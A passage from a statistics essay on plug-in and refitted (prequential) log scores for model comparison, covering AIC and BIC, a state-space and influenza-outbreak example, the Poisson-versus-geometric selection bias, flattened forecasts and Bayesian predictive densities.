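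Adding these up over the $m$ scored outcomes gives the expected difference between each score and the score of the true parameters:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{full-sample:}\quad & +\frac{pm}{2N}\\[4pt]
\text{refitted:}\quad & -\frac p2\sum_{i=n_0}^{N-1}\frac1i\;\approx\;-\frac p2\ln\frac{N}{n_0}\\[4pt]
\text{fixed-fit:}\quad & -\frac{pm}{2n_0}\\[4pt]
\text{rolling-window:}\quad & -\frac{pm}{2w}
\end{aligned}$$

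Hansen derives the full-sample and fixed-fit results for a broad class of criteria that includes the log-likelihood, and gives the logarithmic formula for refitting. Hansen's figures are twice as large as those here because they refer to twice the log-likelihood. Grünwald and de Rooij find the same loss of $1/(2i)$ for a forecast based on $i$ earlier outcomes, in one-parameter families that contain the true distribution. If the model is wrong, the covariance matrix of $g_t$ no longer equals $I$, and another number replaces $p$.

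### A normal mean with 100 observations

In the normal example, these expected values are exact except for the logarithm. The table uses a rolling window of 10 outcomes, with $N=100$ and $n_0=10$, so each score covers the last 90 outcomes. It also gives the standard deviation of each difference across records.

| Plug-in score | Calculation | Expected difference from the true mean's score (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) |
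|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sample | 90 × 1/200 | +0.45 | 0.7 |
| Refitted | −½ × (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/99) = −½ × 2.348 | −1.17 | 1.0 |
| Fixed-fit | −90 × 1/20 | −4.50 | 7.0 |
| Rolling-window | −90 × 1/20 | −4.50 | 2.0 |

The logarithmic approximation for the refitted score, −½ ln 10 = −1.15, is close to the exact figure. The full-sample and fixed-fit scores differ by 4.95 nats on average, even though both use the same model and the same 90 outcomes. An analyst who mistook this gap for a difference between two models would report a likelihood ratio of 141.

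The fixed-fit score varies so much because a single estimate serves for all 90 forecasts. If the average of the first ten outcomes misses the true mean by 0.1, the expected loss over the 90 outcomes is 0.45 nats. If it misses by 0.5, the expected loss is 11.25 nats, and about one record in nine has a miss at least that large. In 19% of records, the fixed-fit forecasts score better than forecasts that use the true mean, because the average of the held-out outcomes happens to miss the true mean in the same direction as the estimate. The rolling window also uses ten outcomes at a time and has the same expected loss averaged over records, but its estimation error changes as the window moves.

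Daily refitting can take a lot of computation for a large model, but refitting after every tenth outcome recovers most of the benefit. The nine fits use 10, 20, and so on up to 90 outcomes, and each supplies the estimates for ten forecasts. The expected loss is ½ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) = 1.41 nats, which is within a quarter of a nat of the loss from ninety daily fits.

### When the choice reverses a ranking

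Two models can rank differently under different versions. Suppose the true mean in the example is 0.2. Model A assumes a mean of 0, and Model B estimates the mean. Model A has nothing to estimate, so its score is the same in every version. That score is lower than the true mean's score by 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats per outcome, or 1.8 nats over the 90 outcomes.

B's expected lead over A is 1.8 + 0.45 = 2.25 nats with full-sample estimates and 1.8 − 1.17 = 0.63 nats with refitting. With the fixed fit it is 1.8 − 4.50 = −2.70 nats, so A is expected to score higher.

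The fixed-fit and refitted results apply to different users, and each user should score the models with the procedure they will follow in practice. A user who can fit the model only once, after ten days, would do better to assume a mean of 0, which is wrong by 0.2, because an estimate from ten outcomes has a standard error of 0.32. A user who refits every day can expect B to forecast better than A once B has been fitted to more than 25 outcomes. A rolling window suits a user who expects the parameters to change and therefore discards old data. If the parameters are in fact constant, that user loses $p/(2w)$ nats per forecast indefinitely.

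No user could make the forecasts behind the full-sample score, because the estimate from all 100 days isn't available when day 11 arrives. Over the whole series, this score can never favour A, because B's family includes a mean of 0. B's maximized likelihood is therefore at least as high as A's, even when A is exactly right.

### Akaike's correction

Over the whole series, $m=N$ and the expected full-sample gain is $p/2$. If the fitted model then forecasts $N$ new outcomes without refitting, it loses $p/(2N)$ per forecast, or $p/2$ in total. A maximized log-likelihood therefore overstates the fitted model's expected score on a new series of the same length by $p$ nats, the sum of the gain on the old data and the loss on the new.

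Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, corrects for this difference. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, write the corrected log-likelihood as

$$\ln p_{\hat\theta}(y_{1:N})-p,$$

and AIC is this quantity multiplied by −2. For the normal mean, the correction is 1 nat.

Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, use a correction half as large as AIC's, $p/(2N)$ per observation or $p/2$ in total. They want to know how well a family would score at its best parameter value, so they remove only the gain from fitting. AIC estimates how well the fitted member will forecast, so it also allows for the loss on new data. Both corrections assume a correct model. Choi and colleagues expect their models to be wrong, but report that the adjustment works well in their experiments.

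In a simulation in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Lindgren (2026) fitted a regression with four parameters to 20 observations, then compared the fitted model with the true one on those observations and on 2,000 new ones. The comparison used a penalty equal, up to a constant, to twice the negated log score. The fitted model had a lower penalty than the true model on the original 20 observations (0.943 versus 1.002) but a higher penalty on the new ones (1.510 versus 1.082).

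Those differences are a gain of 0.03 and a loss of 0.21 nats per observation, while the plug-in formulas give 0.10 for each. Two features of the simulation probably account for much of the discrepancy. Lindgren's forecasts are wider than plug-in forecasts because they allow for uncertainty about the parameters. The new observations also cover a range of inputs twice as wide as in the training data, so many forecasts are extrapolations.

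Gelman and colleagues stress that a correction of this kind is right only on average. In the normal example, the gain from fitting over the whole series has a mean of 0.5 nats and a standard deviation of 0.7, but AIC deducts the same amount for every record. Gelman and colleagues add that counting parameters overstates the overfitting in models with informative priors or a hierarchical structure, because these limit how closely the estimates follow the data.

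Hansen shows that the gain on the old data and the loss on new data are also linked within each record. In the normal example, the gain over the whole series is $\tfrac12Ne^2$ and, given that estimate, the expected loss over $N$ new outcomes is also $\tfrac12Ne^2$. The records with the most inflated full-sample scores therefore produce the worst forecasts. With more parameters, the result holds for correct models in large samples, but the match is looser in small samples. For example, the normal distribution fitted to the town's five days of demand gained 0.56 nats on those days and would lose 0.93 on average over five new ones.

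This link leads to what Hansen calls a winner's curse. If several models are about equally good at their best parameter values, the one with the highest maximized likelihood is likely to have gained the most from fitting, and so to forecast poorly. AIC does not prevent this, because it applies the same penalty to models with the same number of parameters. Hansen considers this a decisive objection to using AIC to choose from a large pool of models.

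### The trap in state-space models

A full-sample score is easy to recognize when the model is a single normal distribution, because every "forecast" is the same. It is much harder to recognize in a state-space model, which describes a hidden quantity that changes over time. For the town's demand, such a model might be

$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\text{N}(0,q),\qquad y_t=x_t+\text{N}(0,r).$$

The hidden state $x_t$ is the underlying level of demand, which drifts from day to day with variance $q$. Recorded demand $y_t$ scatters around that level with variance $r$.

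The Kalman filter calculates the forecasts of this model one day at a time. Suppose that, after day $t-1$, the level has a normal distribution with mean $a$ and variance $V$. The forecast for day $t$ is then normal with mean $a$ and variance $V+q+r$. When $y_t$ arrives, the filter moves the mean by a fraction

$$K=\frac{V+q}{V+q+r}$$

of the forecast error, reduces the variance to $(1-K)(V+q)$, and goes on to the next day. Many models have no such formulas. For those, a particle filter simulates thousands of possible histories, or particles, and gives more weight to the ones that agree with the latest outcome.

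For given values of $q$ and $r$, each forecast depends only on earlier outcomes, and the log scores add up to the log-likelihood. Software computes the likelihood this way to find the $q$ and $r$ that maximize it over the whole record. A final run of the filter with these estimates produces daily forecasts and log scores, whose total is again the maximized log-likelihood. These forecasts are not prequential, even though the filter estimates each day's level using only the days before it, because the estimates of $q$ and $r$, which determine how strongly the filter reacts to each error, depend on the entire record.

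Suppose demand drifts slowly for 300 days and then becomes volatile. With $r=100$, a fit to the first 300 days might give $q=1$, and a fit to the whole record might give $q=25$. The filter with $q=1$ eventually moves its level by 10% of each error, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 10.5. The filter with $q=25$ moves its level by 39% of each error, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 12.8. If demand on day 301 is 40 above both forecasts, the first filter scores −10.5 nats and the second scores −8.3. The second filter leads by 2.2 nats on the first volatile day because its $q$ was estimated from data that include that day and the volatile days after it.

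The problem also occurs in simple methods for point forecasts. The drift method in *Residual diagnostics*, a textbook section, forecasts each value as the previous one plus the average change over the record,

$$\hat y_t=y_{t-1}+\frac{y_T-y_1}{T-1},$$

so even the forecast for day 2 depends on the value of the last day, $y_T$. Course slides in the University of New Mexico's *Evaluating forecast accuracy* write such fitted values as $\hat y_{t\mid t-1}$, the usual notation for a forecast from data up to day $t-1$, but warn that they are often not true forecasts. A forecast that simply repeats the last value has no parameters to estimate, so there the fitted values are true forecasts.

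In bsts, an R package for Bayesian time-series models, the Kalman filter produces one-step prediction errors from the fitted model. A version of the manual page on RDocumentation calls these errors "in-sample" because the parameter values come from their posterior distribution given the complete data. Scott, in *one.step.prediction.errors*, describes an alternative in which the analyst estimates the parameters from the data before a chosen cut-off and runs the filter on the rest.

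That alternative gives a fixed-fit score. The filter still uses the held-out outcomes to update the hidden state, which is legitimate because each outcome enters only after the model has forecast it. *One-step forecasts on test data* describes the same procedure for several common types of model and calls the results "fair" forecasts. An analyst therefore can't tell from the forecast dates which score a program has produced, and has to check which observations were used to estimate the parameters.

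### An influenza outbreak in a boarding school

*Model Comparison*, from the documentation of the epidemic-modelling program camdl, contains an example of the trap. It analyses a 1978 influenza outbreak at a boarding school, using daily counts of the boys in bed over 14 days. It compares three versions of a standard epidemic model in which pupils pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. The Poisson version has two parameters, one for infection and one for recovery, and the count varies around the number infected according to a Poisson distribution. The negative-binomial version adds a third parameter that allows more scatter in the counts. The process-noise version keeps the Poisson counts but uses its third parameter to let the infection rate fluctuate.

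| Log-likelihood (nats) | Poisson | Negative binomial | Process noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized over all 14 days | −61.14 | −58.09 | −56.39 |
| Labelled prequential | −62.52 | −58.45 | −56.51 |
| Fitted to the first 8 days, scored on the last 6 | −22.66 | −24.80 | −22.41 |
| Fitted to the first 4 days, scored on the last 10 | −108.89 | −54.66 | −81.65 |

camdl computed the row labelled prequential by running a particle filter once per model at the maximum-likelihood estimates from the full data. The resulting totals therefore equal the maximized log-likelihoods, apart from simulation error, although the documentation presents needing "no refitting" as an advantage. The largest discrepancy, 1.38 nats, is for the Poisson model, whose particle weights were also the most concentrated. On day 4, when the count jumped from 76 to 225, that model's effective sample size was only about 20 out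 of 5,000 particles.

Day 4 also accounts for nearly all of the difference between the models in this row; on other days their scores are within about 0.3 nats of one another. The day-4 forecasts use estimates from data that include the jump and everything after it, so the row does not show how well any of the models would have forecast the jump at the time.

The scores in the row labelled prequential protect less against overfitting than AIC does, although the documentation says AIC cannot detect overfitting and introduces prequential scoring as the remedy. In that row, the process-noise model leads the Poisson model by 6.00 nats. Its lead is 4.75 nats in maximized log-likelihood, and 3.75 after AIC deducts 1 nat for the extra parameter. The documentation converts the 6.00 nats into a bettor's profit, with $1 growing to about $400 over the outbreak, but nobody could have placed those bets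 before the outbreak was over.

The two rows with held-out data contain real fixed-fit scores, and they rank the models differently. With eight training days, the process-noise model is 0.25 nats ahead of the Poisson model, and the negative-binomial model is last. With four training days, the negative-binomial model leads by 27 nats. The documentation reasonably attributes that result to luck, since the three models' log-likelihoods on the four training days are within 0.2 nats of one another, and so few points barely constrain the infection and recovery rates. The large-sample formula would give an expected loss from estimation of 2.5 nats for the Poisson model and 3.75 for the others. The gaps of 27 and 54 nats show that the formula can fail badly when the data do not identify the parameters.

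The documentation's final summary has another row labelled as a holdout score, with values of −58.49, −57.75 and −55.76. Each is the sum of the eight-day training log-likelihood and the six-day held-out one. Adding the training data moves the negative-binomial model from last place to second, which restores the order of the maximized log-likelihoods. The summary cites the agreement among AIC, the prequential score and the other measures as support for the process-noise model. Since AIC and the supposed prequential score both come from the same maximized likelihoods, their agreement adds little evidence for that model.

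The documentation lists scoring that leaves out future data when computing the posterior distribution of the parameters as a feature the program does not yet offer, noting that "we're plug-in only here". The caveat is accurate, but a plug-in score can still be prequential. A refitted score that began after the eighth day would need only six fits per model.

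## What refitting before each forecast costs

Once there are enough outcomes for a first estimate, an analyst can compute the refitted score in a loop:

1. Estimate $\theta$ by maximum likelihood from $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$.
2. Issue the density $p_{\hat\theta_{1:t-1}}(\cdot\mid y_{1:t-1})$ as the forecast for $y_t$.
3. Observe $y_t$ and add the logarithm of its forecast density to the total.
4. Add $y_t$ to the data and return to step 1.

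In this example, the town's demand on five days is 96, 108, 101, 93 and 112. The utility knows that the standard deviation is 10, estimates only the mean, and starts forecasting after day 1.

| Day | Forecast mean | Demand | Error | Log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 | 108 | +12.0 | −3.94 |
| 3 | 102.0 | 101 | −1.0 | −3.23 |
| 4 | 101.7 | 93 | −8.7 | −3.60 |
| 5 | 99.5 | 112 | +12.5 | −4.00 |

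The refitted score is the total of the last column, −14.77 nats.

### A penalty with no penalty term

In this example there is an exact formula for how far the refitted score falls below the maximized log-likelihood. Write $e_t$ for the forecast error on day $t$. When $y_t$ joins the $t-1$ earlier outcomes, the sum of squared deviations from their mean rises by $e_t^2(t-1)/t$. Adding up these increases gives

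$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar y)^2=\sum_{t=2}^{n}e_t^2-\sum_{t=2}^{n}\frac{e_t^2}{t}.$$

For the five days, the squared deviations from the full-sample mean of 102 add up to 254. The squared forecast errors add up to 376, and the difference of 122 is the last sum. Dividing by twice the variance converts it to nats, so refitting cost 122/200 = 0.61 nats. (This leaves aside the constant part of the log density for day 1, which the refitted score does not include.)

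If the model is correct, $e_t^2$ has expected value $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/(t-1)$, because the outcome and the estimate both vary. Putting this into the formula gives an expected cost of

$$\frac12\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\Big)\approx\frac12\ln n+0.29.$$

That is 2.6 nats after 100 days and 3.7 after 1,000. The standard deviation of this shortfall across records stays below 0.91 nats, however long the records are.

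Other correct, regular models follow the same pattern. With $p$ parameters, the expected gains and losses relative to the true parameters combine to give, on average,

$$\text{refitted score}=\max_\theta \ell(\theta)-\frac p2\ln n+\text{a bounded term}.$$

Information theorists usually write $k$ for the number of parameters, and Grünwald and de Rooij refer to the result as the famous "k over 2 log n formula".

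The first two terms on the right are the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which analysts usually multiply by −2. De Rooij and Grünwald (2005) report in *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* that Schwarz and Rissanen each proposed this criterion in 1978. To use BIC, an analyst fits the model once and subtracts the penalty. The refitted score needs no separate penalty, because early forecasts already lower the score more for a model with more parameters.

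With 100 outcomes, a model with two extra parameters has to raise the maximized log-likelihood by about 4.6 nats to match the smaller model under BIC, compared with 2 nats under AIC. The refitted score requires roughly the same gain as BIC, but the bounded term can shift that requirement by a nat or more, which matters in short records.

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* gives a more general reason why no separate penalty is needed. A large enough family could have a high maximized likelihood for every possible record. But the refitted forecasts multiply to a single joint density, which must integrate to one, so a family can score higher on some records only by scoring lower on others.

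### How much any forecaster must lose

Prequential efficiency helps show whether a better way of handling the parameters could avoid most of this loss. Skouras and Dawid (1999) studied this property in *On efficient probability forecasting systems*, which examines how forecasting systems, especially plug-in systems, behave in long records. Dawid defines a system as efficient for a model family if no other system can build up an unlimited lead over it in total log score. This must hold with probability 1 when a member of the family generates the data, for almost all values of the parameter.

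Plug-in systems meet this standard if their estimates are Fisher efficient, meaning as precise in large samples as the Fisher information allows. Maximum-likelihood estimates in regular models are Fisher efficient. Bayesian systems also meet the standard if the prior density is positive everywhere, so the two kinds of system stay within a bounded distance of each other. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) concludes that the prequential approach is compatible with both schools of statistics and that the arguments for it are separate from the arguments for being Bayesian.

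The words "almost all" are needed because a fixed guess that happens to be right can beat any estimate. Suppose a utility always forecasts a mean of 100. If the true mean is exactly 100, its lead over the refitted forecasts grows without limit, at about ½ ln $n$. If the true mean is 101, the guess loses an average of 0.005 nats a day, and the refitted forecasts can expect to catch up after about two years. Grünwald and Kotłowski cite a theorem of Rissanen's that, for one-parameter families, any forecasting system's expected loss relative to the true parameter must eventually grow at least as fast as ½ ln $n$, except for a set of parameter values with total length zero.

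The plug-in system is often much easier to compute than the equally efficient alternatives. For example, retraining a neural network as data arrive can be feasible even when averaging forecasts over all possible values of its weights is not.

### The first few forecasts

Efficiency describes performance over long records, and the refitted score can fail completely at the start of one. Suppose that, in a model, the chance of rain is unknown but the same every day. If day 1 is dry, the maximum-likelihood estimate is a 0% chance of rain. If day 2 is wet, the model's log score for that day is ln 0, or minus infinity, and the total stays at minus infinity however well the model forecasts later days.

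One remedy, which Grünwald and de Rooij trace to Dawid, is to delay the plug-in forecasts until no outcome can produce an infinite loss. Until then, the analyst uses a simple forecast that does not depend on the data. For rain, this could be a 50% chance every day until there has been at least one wet day and one dry day. If the first wet day is day 6, the six start-up forecasts add 6 ln 2, or about 4.2 nats, to the total loss. This added loss does not affect the comparison if every model uses the same start-up forecasts for the same days.

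The other remedy is to add invented data. For a family whose estimate is an average, an invented outcome $x_0$ with weight $n_0$ changes the estimate after $n$ real outcomes to

$$\hat\mu=\frac{n_0x_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}{n_0+n}.$$

With $x_0=\tfrac12$ and $n_0=1$, the estimated chance of rain after one dry day is 25%, and rain on the second day gives a log loss of 1.39 nats. With $n_0=2$, the chance is 33% and the loss is 1.10 nats. Grünwald and de Rooij note that such an estimate is also the most probable parameter value under a suitable Bayesian prior, so adding invented data amounts to holding a mild prior opinion.

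*The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) uses this remedy in a test that compares survival in two groups and lets researchers check the results continuously. It smooths the estimate with two "virtual" data points, one per group. The test keeps its guarantee against false positives whether the forecasts are plug-in or Bayesian.

The weight of the invented data usually affects only the bounded term, but it can matter more when the parameter is near the edge of its range. After 100 dry days in a row, the best constant forecast in hindsight is a 0% chance of rain, which scores 0. Forecasts score −2.9 nats with $n_0=1$ and −4.6 with $n_0=2$. Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij report in *Following the Flattened Leader* that the worst-case loss grows as ½ ln $n$ with $n_0=1$ and as ln $n$ with $n_0=2$.

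### Data without an order

The refitted score also depends on the order of the outcomes. This is appropriate for daily demand, where the order is part of the forecasting problem. But for a survey of households or a set of blood samples, the order may be arbitrary, such as the order of rows in a file.

Suppose the five demand figures had no dates, and the utility started from an invented outcome of 100 so that it could score all five. The refitted score is −17.73 nats in the order 101, 96, 108, 93, 112, and −18.14 in the order 112, 93, 108, 96, 101. The second order puts the largest and smallest values first, when each one still moves the estimate a lot. The difference of 0.41 nats comes only from the order of the data. The maximized log-likelihood of independent data is the same in every order, so AIC and BIC are too.

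Grünwald and de Rooij mention Rissanen's suggestion of using the order of outcomes that gives the highest score. A full search is possible for five outcomes, which have 120 orders, but not for twenty, which have more than two quintillion. Averaging the score over several random orders takes less computation. The spread of scores across those orders also shows whether a lead of one or two nats could come from the order alone.

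### When the model is wrong

The ½ ln $n$ cost in the demand example depended on the model having the right variance. Suppose the model still fixes the standard deviation at 10, but the true value is 20. Squared forecast errors are then four times as large on average, and so is the last sum in the identity for squared errors. Over 100 days, the expected cost of refitting rises from 2.6 nats to 10.4, even though the model still has only one parameter to estimate. Forecasting with the wrong variance adds a separate loss, which would occur even if the utility knew the mean.

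Grünwald and de Rooij prove a general version of this result for one-parameter exponential families. These are families with densities of the form

$$m_\eta(y)=\frac{h(y)\,e^{\eta X(y)}}{Z(\eta)}.$$

The function $X(y)$ is called the sufficient statistic, because the data affect the estimate only through the average of $X$. For a normal mean or a Poisson distribution, $X(y)$ is $y$. The mean value of $X$, written $\mu$, identifies each member of the family, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\mu$ is the observed average of $X$.

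Let the outcomes be independent draws from a distribution $P$, which need not belong to the family, and let $M_{\mu^*}$ be the member nearest to $P$. Apart from a bounded term, the expected shortfall of the refitted score relative to $M_{\mu^*}$ is

$$\frac12\,\frac{V_1}{V_2}\,\ln n .$$

Here $V_1$ is the variance of $X$ under $P$, and $V_2$ is its variance under $M_{\mu^*}$. If $P$ belongs to the family, the variances are equal and the formula reduces to ½ ln $n$.

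The proof begins with a convenient property of exponential families. The logarithm of the ratio of two members' densities is a linear function of $X$, so its expected value depends on $P$ only through the mean of $X$. Since $P$ and $M_{\mu^*}$ have the same mean, the expected loss from forecasting with $M_{\hat\mu}$ instead of $M_{\mu^*}$ is the same as if $M_{\mu^*}$ had generated the next outcome. That loss is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and for an estimate near $\mu^*$ it is approximately

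$$D(M_{\mu^*}\,\|\,M_{\hat\mu})\approx\frac{(\hat\mu-\mu^*)^2}{2V_2}.$$

After $i$ outcomes, $\hat\mu$ is the average of $i$ independent values with variance $V_1$, so its expected squared error is $V_1/i$. This lowers the expected log-likelihood of the next forecast by $V_1/(2iV_2)$ relative to using $\mu^*$, and summing the $1/i$ terms gives the logarithm. The ratio $V_1/V_2$ appears because the true variance $V_1$ determines how far the estimate tends to be from $\mu^*$, and the model's variance $V_2$ determines how heavily the log-likelihood penalizes that error.

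Most of the full proof shows that the errors in this approximation add up to a bounded amount. That step requires an invented first outcome and a limit on how heavy the tails of $P$ can be. For the families that Grünwald and de Rooij checked, including the Poisson, geometric, normal and Pareto, a finite fourth moment of $P$ is enough.

The variance ratio can also be less than 1. In an extreme example from the paper, every outcome is 4 and the model is Poisson. The estimate is exactly 4 from the first outcome onwards, so refitting causes no further loss of log-likelihood, although the Poisson model is badly wrong.

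Earlier theorists found the usual ½ ln $n$ because they either assumed the model was correct or studied families that contain every possible distribution of a single outcome. The rain model is such a family because it includes every possible chance of rain. When analysts compare separate families, at most one can contain the true distribution, so the variance ratio for the others may be far from 1.

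The Bayesian score and normalized maximum likelihood are alternatives to the plug-in score that keep the penalty at ½ ln $n$ under mild conditions, even if the model is wrong. Normalized maximum likelihood divides the maximized likelihood of the observed record by the sum of the maximized likelihoods of all possible records. In the example of two days of rain or dry weather, that sum was 2.5.

### Poisson against geometric

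Suppose a hospital averages four emergency admissions a day and wants to know whether a Poisson or a geometric distribution describes the counts better. Both families have one parameter, the mean $\mu$. The Poisson variance is $\mu$, which is 4 here, and the geometric variance is $\mu(\mu+1)$, which is 20. The table gives the leading term of the log-likelihood lost by refitting before each forecast.

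| Distribution of the data | Cost to the Poisson model | Cost to the geometric model | Tilt towards geometric at $n=30$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | ½ ln $n$ | ¹⁄₁₀ ln $n$ | 1.4 |
| Geometric | ⁵⁄₂ ln $n$ | ½ ln $n$ | 6.8 |

The variance ratio is 20/4 = 5 for the Poisson model when the data are geometric, and 4/20 = 1/5 for the geometric model when the data are Poisson. The loss from refitting is therefore smaller for the geometric model in both cases. BIC deducts the same penalty from both models, so its penalties cancel in the comparison.

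A tilt of 1.4 nats is modest compared with the evidence that 30 counts usually provide. If the data are Poisson with mean 4, the nearest geometric distribution loses 0.415 nats per outcome on average. The tilt then offsets the evidence from about three days of admissions, so it is most likely to change the choice of model in short or unusual records. The variance ratios, $\mu+1$ and $1/(\mu+1)$, become more extreme as the mean $\mu$ increases.

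The theorem helped explain a result that had surprised de Rooij and Grünwald in their simulations. They drew samples of up to 30 counts from a Poisson or a geometric distribution with mean 4 and applied nine selection criteria to each sample, including an ideal benchmark that used the true mean. For the plug-in criterion, both models used the same simple forecast until the first nonzero count, so this start-up rule could not affect the choice between them.

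Only the plug-in criterion had a bias that grew substantially with the sample size. At $n=30$, it was more than seven times as likely to mistake a Poisson sample for geometric as to make the opposite mistake. With equal numbers of samples from the two distributions, it had the highest error rate of all the criteria. Even when only 10% of the samples were Poisson, it did worse than the benchmark from about $n=25$. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates for the two kinds of sample, so in larger samples it depends mostly on the rate that falls more slowly.

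Choosing the model with the higher maximized likelihood had the opposite bias. It misclassified geometric samples as Poisson about four times as often as the reverse at mean 4, and about twenty times as often at mean 16. AIC and BIC would make the same choices, because both models have one parameter. De Rooij and Grünwald suggest that the Poisson family is more flexible in a way that the parameter count does not measure. They found a Bayesian criterion most reliable.

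They also tested calibration, using samples of eight counts with mean 8. They converted each criterion's score difference into a probability that the sample was Poisson, then compared that probability with the actual share of Poisson samples. The plug-in and maximized-likelihood criteria were the worst calibrated. For the plug-in criterion, they report a probability of 0.6 for samples of which only 20% were Poisson. That would be a bias towards the Poisson model, which contradicts their error rates, so the two numbers may be swapped.

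### Correcting the forecast

Grünwald and Kotłowski proved in 2010 that no estimator of the mean can remove the tilt in general if every forecast has to be a member of the family. When the data come from another exponential family with the same sufficient statistic and range of means, the cost must eventually grow at least as fast as ½($V_1/V_2$) ln $n$ for almost all values of the true mean. Every commonly used one-parameter family, except the one for yes-or-no events such as rain, has a counterpart of this kind with a larger variance, so its cost can exceed ½ ln $n$.

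Their proof uses the same estimates in two families. Suppose the data are geometric, and a forecaster uses some method to estimate the mean of a Poisson model. She could put the same estimates into the geometric model, which is correct. By Rissanen's theorem, her expected loss there must grow at least as fast as ½ ln $n$ for almost all means, which sets a minimum for the squared errors of her estimates. An error of a given size adds $V_1/V_2$ times as much expected loss in the Poisson model as in the geometric one. At mean 4 that factor is 5, so no method of estimating the Poisson mean can generally reduce the expected loss below ⁵⁄₂ ln $n$.

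A forecast slightly outside the family can. Grünwald and Kotłowski propose a "slightly squashed" version of the maximum-likelihood forecast,

$$m'_{\hat\mu_n}(y)=m_{\hat\mu_n}(y)\,\frac{1+\dfrac{\big(X(y)-\hat\mu_n\big)^2}{2n\,V(\hat\mu_n)}}{1+\dfrac1{2n}},$$

where $V(\hat\mu_n)$ is the variance of $X$ under the fitted member. The total probability is still 1, because the squared distance divided by the variance averages 1 under that member. The correction lowers the density of outcomes within one standard deviation of the mean and raises the density of those further away.

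Suppose the estimated Poisson mean after ten days is 4, so the standard deviation is 2. The correction multiplies the probability of four admissions by 0.95, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.05 nats if four patients arrive. It multiplies the probability of twelve admissions by 1.71, which raises the log-likelihood by 0.54 nats if twelve arrive. The probabilities of two and six admissions, which are one standard deviation from the mean, do not change. The correction gets smaller as $n$ grows.

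On average, the correction changes the log score of a forecast by about

$$\frac1{2n}\left(\frac{V_1}{V_2}-1\right).$$

The plug-in forecast loses $V_1/(2nV_2)$ through estimation, so the corrected forecast loses $1/(2n)$ whatever the variance ratio. The corrected forecast's losses again add up to ½ ln $n$. The correction removes the leading term of the tilt by improving a Poisson model's forecasts of geometric data, where the total loss falls from ⁵⁄₂ ln $n$ to ½ ln $n$, and worsening a geometric model's forecasts of Poisson data, where it rises from ¹⁄₁₀ ln $n$ to ½ ln $n$.

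Kotłowski and colleagues extend the method, which they call flattening, to families with several parameters and show that it brings the extra log loss back to $(p/2)\ln n$. Their result holds for individual records, with no assumed distribution for the data, if the outcomes are bounded and the estimates stay away from the edge of the parameter range. For unbounded independent outcomes with a finite fourth moment, it holds with probability 1. In the rain model, flattening also prevents the infinite loss at the start, because after one dry day the forecast is a 33% chance of rain, without any invented data.

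When the researchers repeated the Poisson-geometric simulation with a million trials for each error rate, flattening greatly improved the plug-in criterion. At mean 4, its error rate fell with sample size almost as fast as the benchmark's. At mean 16, it fell somewhat more slowly than the error rates of the Bayesian and maximized-likelihood criteria. Some bias towards the geometric model remained, mostly when the data were geometric and that model was therefore the right answer. The researchers suspect that this bias comes from the bounded terms, which the theory leaves out. They consider the Bayesian criterion somewhat more reliable but note that it may take too much computation for some models.

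### A bias or a real loss

Whether the tilt is a fault depends on why the hospital is comparing the models. If it will forecast admissions by plugging in the latest estimate, the extra loss is real. Suppose the data are geometric and the hospital has 30 days of records. Estimation error adds 0.083 nats to the Poisson model's expected loss on the next forecast, compared with 0.017 for the geometric model. A score that added only 0.017 for both models would overstate how well the Poisson model forecasts. Grünwald and de Rooij's analysis supports this reading, because it derives the total loss by adding up the expected losses of the individual forecasts.

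The geometric model's small estimation loss on Poisson data is also real. After 30 days, it loses only 0.003 nats to estimation error on the next forecast, compared with 0.017 for the Poisson model. But the geometric model loses another 0.415 nats because its distribution has the wrong shape, so the Poisson model still forecasts much better. The refitted score counts both losses. A hospital that plans to use flattened or Bayesian forecasts should score those instead, because their estimation losses are different.

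The tilt is a bias if the aim is to identify the family that generated the data. An epidemiologist might ask whether admissions follow a Poisson distribution because that would be consistent with patients falling ill independently and at a constant rate. The fact that a geometric model loses little log-likelihood when its mean is estimated from Poisson data is irrelevant to that question. The epidemiologist needs a score whose loss from estimation does not depend on the variance ratio, such as the Bayesian or flattened score.

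## Forecast densities that allow for parameter uncertainty

After five days, the utility's average demand is 102, and its plug-in forecast for day 6 is a normal curve with mean 102 and standard deviation 10. This standard deviation is too small; it would be correct only if 102 were the true mean. Daily demand varies around the true mean with variance 100, and the five-day average varies around it with variance 100/5 = 20. The forecast error therefore has variance 100 + 20 = 120 and standard deviation 10.95.

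A plug-in density contains only the first kind of error, so it is too narrow, as are the forecast intervals that come from it. Kuboki warns that treating the estimate as the known truth can seriously understate the spread of future outcomes. The Bayesian predictive density contains both kinds, because it averages over the parameter values that remain plausible:

$$p(y\mid y_{1:n})=\int p_\theta(y)\,\pi(\theta\mid y_{1:n})\,d\theta .$$

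Here $\pi(\theta\mid y_{1:n})$ is the posterior density of the parameters. With a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every value of the mean, the posterior for the town's mean demand is normal with mean 102 and variance 20. Averaging the normal curves over this posterior gives a normal forecast with mean 102 and variance 120.

### Aitchison's comparison

In 1975 the statistician John Aitchison compared "estimative" (plug-in) and "predictive" (Bayesian) forecasts. He judged them by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the forecast, averaged over the data that might have produced the forecast. This average is the expected log score lost by not knowing the parameters.

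George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, restate two of his results. The first is that if the true parameter comes from the prior, no forecast has a lower expected loss than the Bayesian predictive density. For given past data, a forecaster who issues the density $q$ expects the log score

$$\int \pi(\theta\mid y_{1:n})\int p_\theta(y)\ln q(y)\,dy\,d\theta=\int p(y\mid y_{1:n})\ln q(y)\,dy .$$

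The right side is the expected score of $q$ when the outcome comes from the predictive density. Since the log score is strictly proper, the best choice of $q$ is the predictive density.

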